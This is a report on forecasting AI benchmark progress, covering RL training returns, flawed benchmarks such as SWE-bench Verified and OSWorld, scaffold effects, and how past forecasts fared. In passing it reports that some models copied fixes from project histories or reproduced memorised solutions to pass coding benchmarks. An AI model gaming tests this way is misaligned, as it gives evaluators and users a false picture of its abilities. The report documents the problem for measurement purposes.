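An environment can raise a benchmark score only if the agent learns something it can use on new tasks. The evidence for this kind of learning is strongest when the new tasks closely resemble the old ones. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained small language models to answer questions by searching fictional worlds. The agents' scores stayed the same at every level of difficulty in a new world of the same size that shared no facts with the training data. The agents had learned how to search instead of memorising answers, but the new questions had the same form as the old ones.

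Gains on established benchmarks are less even. *EnvScaler* (2026) generated environments in which models use software tools, then trained three models to imitate successful runs. Average scores rose by 11.57 percentage points on ACEBench-Agent and 8.67 on BFCL-MT, but only 4.29 on Tau-Bench, all of which test multi-step tool use. The study attributes the larger gains to how well its environments trained the skills that ACEBench-Agent and BFCL-MT emphasise. RL then raised the scores further, though these gains varied more between models.

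*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that training on programming problems transferred to maths. It compared Llama 3.1 8B trained on 20,000 synthetic programming problems from four environments with the same model trained on 25,000 real problems from programming contests. The model trained on synthetic problems scored higher on two maths tests and was more likely to solve new programming problems within ten attempts. The study treats the number of environments as a way to scale training, separate from the number of tasks, but this comparison can't isolate that effect because the two sets of problems also differed in origin and content.

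Results from small models may understate how well frontier agents transfer what they learn. *EnvScaler* suggests that larger models explore more effectively during RL, while smaller ones are more likely to learn poor strategies from noisy rewards. But people who build frontier training data also see limits to transfer. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI's Chetan Rane says that some generalisation happens but has fundamental limitations. An environment founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other skills. Epoch AI's finding of no acceleration on WeirdML V2 is also consistent with limited transfer, if developers had done little training under its unusual conditions.

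Gains from training in reinforcement-learning environments should transfer best to new tasks in a familiar format, less well to a different kind of software, and least well to work with different tools and standards of success. A benchmark with a public description and an automatic grader is likely to become more familiar to agents over time, because developers can commission similar environments for training.

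### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Returns to RL compute also depend on how good the model is before RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applied RL to models with different amounts of pretraining. Models that were better at predicting text before RL scored higher after it. The correlation between prediction error and final score ranged from −0.93 to −0.99 and was strongest after the most RL. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster during RL.

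The result makes it difficult to separate the effect of environment spending from that of the rest of the training budget, because the same environments may bring larger gains with a stronger base model. The result also complicates forecasts based on a single RL run. The S-curve for RL compute has a ceiling, but the study found that researchers can't identify it reliably without a run long enough to approach saturation. Most runs cover only the earlier part of the curve, where *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Until the curve begins to flatten, going from $1 million to $2 million adds as many points as going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

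### Whether rapid progress came from a low starting point

This pattern supports an argument that the rapid pace of progress since 2024 was partly temporary. Developers initially used very little compute for RL compared with pretraining, so they could increase it much faster than their total budgets. Once RL takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

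Suppose a developer uses 5% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. It can increase RL compute 20-fold, making the two equal, while less than doubling its total training compute. That increase is 4.3 doublings, each of which adds to the score. To repeat it while keeping RL and pretraining equal, the developer would have to increase total training compute 20-fold, which takes just over two years at fourfold annual growth. If the first increase took one year, RL's yearly contribution would then fall by more than half. Overall progress would slow by less, because pretraining and algorithms would continue to improve.

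The example's starting point is realistic. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Qwen's developers used about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and that Google had probably used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By contrast, the coding company Cursor scaled RL 20-fold for Composer 1.5 and used more compute for it than for pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). By February, more than half of Scale AI's training work involved RL, up from less than a quarter six months earlier, although this measures a supplier's workload and not its customers' compute.

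If leading developers reached the same point as Cursor in early 2026, progress should have slowed during the year. The benchmark results show little sign of this:

- OSWorld's record gained 2.0 in log-odds a year between December 2025 and July 2026, compared with 2.1 during 2025.
- The Epoch index rose at an annual rate of about 12 points between the start of 2026 and mid-August, compared with 12.4 during 2025.
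- METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes about five months earlier, a doubling time of 131 days would have given about 12 hours, and the slower 196-day trend about 9.

The METR comparison is weak because the error in both measurements is large. OpenAI's 80% horizon on its staff's own tasks grew more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies, which is some evidence of a slowdown in reliable work.

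*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, provides a less direct test. It gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and measures how quickly they improve with feedback. Among frontier models released since September 2025, this learning speed doubled about every three months. The agents' weights don't change while they work, so the result can't show whether returns to RL training have fallen. But it gives no sign that the agents produced by that training had stopped improving quickly.

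The low-base argument could still correctly explain the faster trend but be wrong about when it would end. Leading developers do not publish RL's share of their compute, so RL may still have had room to grow. Training may also have become more efficient. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that data on RL scaling are thin and that the compute RL needs for a given result has probably fallen a lot since o1 and o3. Better pretraining could also have delayed a slowdown. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems by January 2026, which would give its RL runs stronger models to start from.

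For a question that closes in 2027, the recent trend is therefore still the best central forecast, with some allowance for a slowdown. On a benchmark where the best agent scores 50% today, lengthening the doubling time from 131 to 196 days lowers the one-year forecast from 76% to 68%. Giving the slower trend a one-in-three chance lowers the average forecast by less than three points, but the lower end of the range should move down further. News that a leading developer spends as much on RL as on pretraining would be a good reason to give the slower trend more weight.

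## When the measurement itself changes

All the methods described so far assume that next year's score will come from the same test, run the same way, as last year's, but often it doesn't. A forecast can fail even when models improve exactly as expected, because someone repaired the tasks, changed the scaffold or stopped publishing results.

### OSWorld's changing tasks

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the problems with the original OSWorld. About ten people spent roughly two months on about 300 reported problems, many of them caused by live websites. One site had removed the export function that a task needed, and a car-rental site had begun requiring visitors to prove they were human. In other tasks, the grader rejected correct work. For example, one task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and an agent could reasonably either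 change the blank line between them or leave it unchanged.

XLANG Lab published the repaired tasks in the same place as the old ones. It says it changed instructions only when necessary, to keep new scores comparable with earlier ones, but Epoch AI found that the update affected most of the tasks.

Fixing a benchmark's broken tasks can raise an agent's score even when the agent hasn't improved. Suppose a tenth of the tasks reject every correct answer, and an agent passes a share *q* of the others. It scores 0.9*q* before the repair and about *q* afterwards. If *q* is 50%, the score rises from 45% to 50%, or 0.2 in log-odds, which is about five weeks of progress at OSWorld's 2025 rate. If *q* is 90%, the score rises from 81% to 90%, or 0.75 in log-odds, which is more than four months at that rate. The same repair therefore distorts a trend line much more when scores are high.

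A forecaster could not have been sure whether correcting the tasks would raise or lower scores. OpenAI's agent scored lower on the corrected tasks than OpenAI had reported for the original ones, but different people ran the two tests, so it is unclear how much of the drop, if any, came from the corrections.

Tasks also break between repairs. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks use live data from the internet. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York, and its grader checks for items at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to software packages, websites and other outside dependencies had broken 12 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks since its release.

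A benchmark's scores may also track a different skill from the one its name suggests. Epoch AI found that agents can do about 15% of OSWorld's tasks with only a terminal, and can replace much of the clicking in another 30% with Python scripts. If an agent that solves 40% of each kind of task learns to solve 90% of the tasks in these two groups, its overall score rises to 62.5% even if it gets no better at using the mouse. A forecaster who expects rapid progress in coding should therefore expect some of it to appear in OSWorld scores.

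Graders on other desktop and web tests also wrongly reject work often enough to matter. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reached this conclusion after reviewing 150 runs marked as failures on five benchmarks. The study did not check runs marked as successes, so it can't show whether scores are too low overall.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The record score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, while its 500 tasks stayed the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). The most common fault was a test that required one particular implementation. In one task, the hidden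 tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so if none could be solved, the maximum score would be about 84%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, for a maximum of 90% to 95%. By June 2026 the record was 95.5%, slightly above the highest of these estimates. The model that set it failed only about 22 tasks, so it must have passed at least 60 or so of the 82 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible.

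Exposure to the solutions in training probably explains some of this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one task, its written reasoning described release notes for a later version of the software, which named a parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or specific details of it for some tasks. This is strong evidence that their training data included some of the solutions. It doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. OpenAI gives no estimate, and a better model may also guess unstated requirements from the surrounding code.

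OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

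Some faults help the agent, so it can score 80.3% on a benchmark even when 30% of the tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the most common complaint from OpenAI's reviewers was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass.

Software projects also apply a higher standard than passing the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written fixes alongside the original human fixes, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had once merged, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, and the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

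The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not conclude that they are incapable of acceptable work. The study also does not establish that the gap between scores and acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores, with a standard error of 5.5, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that had been the best at release. The gap does not affect a forecast of the benchmark score itself, but it matters to anyone using that forecast to predict how much work agents will take over.

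### How far elicitation can move one model's score

Elicitation can change a score as much as a new model does. Each row of this table compares results for a single model.

| Model and benchmark | Change | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, OSWorld-Verified | More steps | 9.1% | 23.0% |
| o3, OSWorld-Verified | Agent S2.5 scaffold | 23.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI's Codex scaffold instead of a plain terminal | 38.3% | 50.7% |
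| Claude Fable 5.2, OWE-Bench | Best of eight attempts instead of the average | 54.6% | 68.3% |

The first three rows come from XLANG Lab and the Center for AI Safety. The score for o3 rose from 9.1% to 56.0%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, which is more than the OSWorld record rose in all of 2025. A forecaster who had only the lowest score would have badly underestimated what people could already do with the model.

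The last row comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks. Taking the best of eight attempts added 14 to 18 points to the scores of the seven strongest models, but the grader chose the best attempt in hindsight. When agents chose using their own test results, they kept only about half of the gain.

Some score gaps between scaffolds come from differences in speed. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Codex than in Terminus-2, a plain scaffold. When they allowed up to 32 times as long per task, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, it fell from 30 points to 5. Time limits can also change which model leads. On OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2 when time is short but lower at the full limit.

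A larger computing budget raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets than usual and let them submit repeatedly. Going beyond the usual token budget added about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but only 1.3 on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on SWE-bench Pro, where the usual budgets are already large. Repeated submissions added 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it was not.

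These gains are generous estimates because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. Their FrontierMath sample also had only 12 problems. They found that newer models generally reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks more reliably. Scores at a small fixed budget may therefore rise more slowly than scores at a large one. Forecasters should take the trend from runs with about the same budget as the forecasting question allows.

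### Why scores from different sources should stay apart

Even repeated runs of the same agent produce different scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run picked. Hardware and resource limits can move coding scores by several more points, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026).

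Random errors partly cancel over many scores, but differences between sources may not. Early results often come from researchers using a simple scaffold, and later ones from developers who have tuned everything for their own model. Combining them in one trend makes progress look faster than it was. GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% on SWE-bench Pro in the Center for AI Safety's plain terminal, while OpenAI reported 54.4%. That difference is 0.65 in log-odds, which is about two months of progress at the rate Pro's record rose. A forecaster who used the Center's figure for one model and a developer's figure for the next could mistake that difference for progress.

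New benchmark versions cause similar breaks. Terminal-Bench version 4.0 changed the time and memory limits, fixed tasks and removed saturated ones. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and the benchmark's makers remove 40 that every agent solves. Its score falls from 80% to 67% (40 of 60), although it is as capable as before. Removing faulty tasks raises scores instead. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), dropping the tasks flagged by an automated audit raised six leading Terminal-Bench 2 results by 6 to 14 points.

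If a forecaster has to join two versions, the best way is to run the same agents on both. Buchanan and colleagues did this with 19 agents after repairing 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The fitted line was

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score,

with both scores in percentage points. An agent at 70% on the old version should therefore score about 75% on the new one. The ranking hardly changed, but individual scores moved by up to 12 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code ended up more than 7 points above the line. The conversion is good enough for a long trend and too rough for a close question.

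### What developers choose to publish

Developers decide which benchmarks to run, which settings to use and which results to release. When OpenAI first reported GPT-5.6 Sol's results on OSWorld 2.0, it published only a partial score, 62.6%. According to Steel.dev, the strict score of 27.3% came from a separate run by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's co-authors. If nobody else had tested the model, a forecasting question about strict scores could have been resolved without counting it.

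When a developer stops using a test, the record score becomes the highest among fewer companies. OpenAI had well-documented reasons to drop SWE-bench Verified. But METR notes that Anthropic's models had led that benchmark for most of its history, so OpenAI also had less to lose by leaving. Outsiders can't easily separate the two motives, and OpenAI's later scores would be missing under either one.

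Some strong models are available to only a few testers. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Benchmark makers without access to such a model can't record its score, so the best scores they publish may lag the best existing model by months.

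Developers and researchers also move to harder tests as old ones saturate. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified when *OSWorld 2.0* reported the model's strict score of 20.6% on the new test. First scores are low partly because of how people build these tests. For OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a frontier agent's average got two-thirds of the way to the estimated ceiling, and kept 26 of roughly 400 candidates that had passed automated checks. They acknowledge that this makes their scores low by design. A low first score on a filtered test is therefore weak evidence that agents will find ordinary work of the same kind difficult.

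### An audit of the public evidence

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones but became an audit of the data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Public estimates of training compute exist for 43 of them and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven have both. Compute estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, and none of the 35 open-weight systems has a METR horizon. These gaps are a serious obstacle to any forecast that fits agents' abilities directly to compute.

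The evidence also comes from few sources. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon work. That total matches two horizons, at 50% and 80%, for each of 26 models. If Costa counted them that way, counting each model once would lower METR's share to 58%. Either way, METR supplies most of the results, and errors in its tasks or methods could affect all of its results together.

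Costa also compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original task suite and the January 2026 one. The slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so a doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Dividing the old suite's 165-day doubling time by 1.21 gives about 137 days, so the change of tasks explains most of the drop to 131 days on the new suite. Seven models are too few for a precise conversion, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 31 models.

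Costa recommends that every dated forecast report six things:

1. What exactly the forecast is about, and which systems or tasks it covers.
2. The benchmark's version, its history of changes and any method used to link versions.
3. The model, scaffold, tools, grader and computing budget.
4. The data in which the predictor and the outcome appear together, and how the forecast handles missing data.
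5. The sources, how far they depend on each other, and any independent replications.
6. A backtest with rules fixed in advance.

One author chose the sample, so its percentages don't describe all AI systems, and developers' private records may be much fuller. The list is still a good standard for outsiders. It doesn't require perfect data, and Costa accepts that a forecast based on release dates can be useful when compute figures are missing.

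### Adjusting the forecast

The simplest adjustment is to fit the trend only to scores from the benchmark release, scaffold type and budget that the question names, even if this leaves fewer points. Older scores can still help estimate the rate of progress if the forecaster converts them using models tested under both setups, but the forecast's range should include the conversion error.

An error audit gives a better starting ceiling than a guess, provided the forecaster counts only tasks whose grading rejects correct work. The forecaster should then add back any faulty tasks that agents already pass. On SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, subtracting GPT-5.2's 31 unexpected successes from the 82 faulty tasks left 51, which raised the ceiling from 84% to about 90%. The record score passed both ceilings, so the audited figure works best as one scenario beside a ceiling near 100%. The higher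 ceiling should get more weight if the benchmark's makers are likely to repair the tasks or if solutions are public.

The remaining adjustment is for the gap between what models can do and what anyone publishes, which is partly due to delay. If a benchmark gains 2.0 in log-odds a year and results appear three months after a model's release, the published score trails by 0.5 in log-odds, so it is 71% when the newest model could score 80%. The forecaster should subtract this delay only when the fitted trend uses release dates and the question resolves on published results. A trend fitted to publication dates already includes the usual delay.

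The other part is the chance that no qualifying result appears at all. If *r* is the current record, *s* is the expected record when someone does publish a new result, and *m* is the chance that nobody does, the average forecast is

(1 − *m*)*s* + *mr*.

If the record is 40%, the expected new score is 60% and the chance of no new result (*m*) is one in four, the average forecast is 55%. The range should also include a separate chance that the record stays at exactly 40%, which a smooth curve would leave out. A forecaster has reason to raise *m* as soon as a developer announces that it will stop reporting a benchmark, and to lower it if the benchmark's makers commit to testing new models themselves.

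## How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Several groups published dated forecasts of AI benchmark scores for 2025 and 2026. Most combined trends with judgment instead of following one formula, and their errors suggest how far off a careful forecast can be after a year.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about what benchmark scores would be at the end of 2025. It recruited most of them through X and its own newsletter. About three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI notes that half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they probably expected faster progress than almost anyone else.

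| Benchmark | Starting score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |

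Among the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, by 0.55 in log-odds, and too low for Cybench (by 1.03), OSWorld (0.57) and FrontierMath (0.03). On average, the forecasts were 0.27 too low, which could easily be chance with only four benchmarks. The root-mean-square error was 0.65, or about 16 percentage points for a forecast of 50%.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges did contain it. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome, so the 684 ranges amount to only five tests. The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, because Epoch AI raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The same people did much worse on revenue, where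 only 58% of their ranges contained the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was almost twice the median forecast.

The close match on RE-Bench is also less certain than it looks, because the question covered all seven problems but the result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. Some respondents forecast scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82, probably because they had not considered that scores had a limit.

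### Why the survey missed on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, so the reasons for the errors are partly guesswork. On Cybench, Epoch AI found that many people stressed the difficulty of the challenges and didn't extend the existing trend. A straight line in log-odds from the first score, 17.5% in August 2024, to the 35% that respondents saw in December would have given 90% a year later, eight points above the actual score. The median forecast was twenty points below the actual score.

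Many respondents also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. But Anthropic did publish a high score. It set up 39 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, according to Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

Respondents argued that SWE-bench Verified's coding tasks suited reasoning models and that companies worked hard to improve their scores on the benchmark. Both arguments were reasonable, and Epoch AI is unsure why the record didn't come closer to 90%. All the models Epoch AI had tested had solved 87% of the tasks between them, which may be part of the reason. A single model would have had to solve slightly more than that to reach the median forecast.

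Incorrect starting scores probably contributed to both misses. The organisers told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The starting score of 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified was too high because it came from the best of five attempts per task, while the question allowed only one. The record with one attempt was 62% in December 2024.

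The table below applies the log-odds gain implied by each median forecast to a more comparable starting score. For FrontierMath, it uses forecasts made after o3.

| Benchmark | Starting score given | Comparable starting score | Median forecast | Forecast with the same gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 83% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |
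| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | 18.7% | about 51% | about 43% | 40.7% |

Correcting the starting scores moves all three forecasts closer to the result. The correction is rough, because some people forecast SWE-bench Verified from the older 55% and others probably didn't think in terms of a gain. It also doesn't make the trend line for Cybench accurate, since a line through 45% in December would have reached 98%. Still, checking who measured the current record, and under what rules, could reduce error as much as choosing a better curve.

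### How o3 changed the forecasts

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open. The model raised the record on FrontierMath, a benchmark then less than two months old, from 2% to 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual result, and o3 exceeded that forecast a year early. The median forecast made after the announcement was about 10 points too high.

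The survey's overall median of 40% was so accurate partly because these errors cancelled out. About a third of the ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and two-thirds after it. With a different mix, the median could have been many points higher or lower.

Later respondents had reason to raise their forecasts, but many put too much weight on a single result. Epoch AI's analyst made the same mistake in May 2025, when he expected the record to be clearly above 50% by December. The 24% was also OpenAI's own figure, while the final result came from Epoch AI, whose best measurement of o3 was 18.7%. Respondents could not have known about that difference at the time.

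### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* forecast scores of 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified for "mid-2025", which a co-author later said meant the end of August.

Early assessments changed quickly. In mid-July, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) reported records of 45.2% and 75% and suggested that the two milestones might take twice as long as predicted. Within three weeks, CoACT-1 had reached 60.8% on OSWorld. By early October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged progress to be only weeks behind the scenario.

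On OSWorld, that was right if scaffolded systems count. Agent S3's best-of-ten score of 69.9% came on 3 October, about five weeks after the deadline. The 85% prediction for SWE-bench Verified came true between five and ten months late. The single-attempt record was still about 81% in early 2026, then passed both 85% and 90% before the middle of the year.

*Checking in on AI-2027* counted Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82%, which came from running several attempts in parallel. Commenters objected that an internal scoring model had been used to pick the best attempt and that nobody knew how many attempts there were. They also pointed out that *AI 2027* had never specified which score it counted as the record when it made its forecast. The next table gives the share of the predicted gain, in log-odds, that agents had achieved by August 2025 under different assumptions.

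| Benchmark and scores counted | Score at the start | Best score by August 2025 | Share of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, any scaffold | 38.1% | 60.8% | 84% |
| OSWorld, model working alone | 38.1% | 43.9% | 22% |
| SWE-bench Verified, the scenario's starting score | 72% | 74.5% | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, public leaderboard at the start | 65.4% | 74.5% | 40% |
| SWE-bench Verified, parallel attempts | 70.3% | 80.2% | 62% |

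The OSWorld rows also span July 2025, when the benchmark's tasks changed, which raised some models' scores and lowered others'. So the same forecast can look nearly right or badly wrong even when people agree on what the agents did.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress with the pace in each quantitative prediction. For example, if agents took eight months to reach a score that the scenario predicted they would reach in four, the pace was 50%. The project estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

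This figure depends on how the project combines its predictions. It first takes the mean or median within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then combines the categories, which gives 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the fifteen predictions concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged about 53%.

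Giving the categories equal weight makes sense for judging the scenario as a whole, because the seven compute forecasts aren't independent signs of progress. But neither average is a good way to correct a benchmark forecast. The project called progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow, while METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the project's April 2025 model. It grew at 66% of the pace of the faster curve that the project had published by mistake.

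### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Cotra registered her forecasts for 2025 on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. Her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, but she still came third in the AI Digest survey because most other forecasters made larger errors.

On 14 January 2026, she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported that year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she set her forecast a little higher in case the recent, faster trend continued.

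Claude Opus 4.6 made this forecast look too low within weeks, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) gave more weight to results on individual tasks than to that uncertain estimate. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. The post's new guess was that agents' time horizons would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure them.

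In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. If time horizons double every 131 days from the model's release in April, they will reach about 65 hours at the end of December. Her first forecast was therefore probably too low, but the revised one may be too high.

She also made ten forecasts about specific achievements in 2026. She gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, such as planning a child's birthday party, and a 20% chance for each of five harder tasks, such as planning a wedding, so she expected about five successes in total. She reviewed the forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) on 13 August, about 60% of the way through the period. AI had probably managed three of the easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game, making a simple visual novel and solving the hardest problem at the International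 Mathematical Olympiad. Among the harder ones, only publishing a paper in a top maths or computer-science journal was arguably achievable.

Her impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had forecast. If the maths paper counts, four of the expected five successes had occurred, which is about a third faster than an even pace. Without it, progress was exactly on schedule. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

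### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In 2022, it asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about risks to humanity, and 38 of those questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities these forecasters gave to the AI results that occurred.

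| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the rule. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which a trend line predicts unusually well.

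The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the survey wave that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33%, five years ahead of that forecast.

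GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems, a sample so small that the Wilson interval runs from 15% to 58%. But the question asks for the best published score, so it will resolve at 33% or higher even if GPT-5.2 was lucky. Forecasters predicting a record on a small test need to allow for lucky results, which can raise the record but never lower it.

In a later survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast METR's longest 80% time horizon for the end of 2026, from a starting value of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for members of the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was close to the other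 two, with almost eight months of the year left.

The experts' median implied a doubling time of about 216 days, longer than even the 196 days of METR's trend since 2019. A doubling time of 131 days would have given 5.8 hours. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. At the 131-day pace, the horizon would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours in only about six months. Panelists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the forecast makes sense only if they expected a large one to begin almost immediately.

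### Forecasts for 2026 so far

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which the AI Futures Project announced in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey closed on 25 January, and its questions resolve on 31 December. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has markets that copy some of these questions. Their prices show what bettors expected early in the year.

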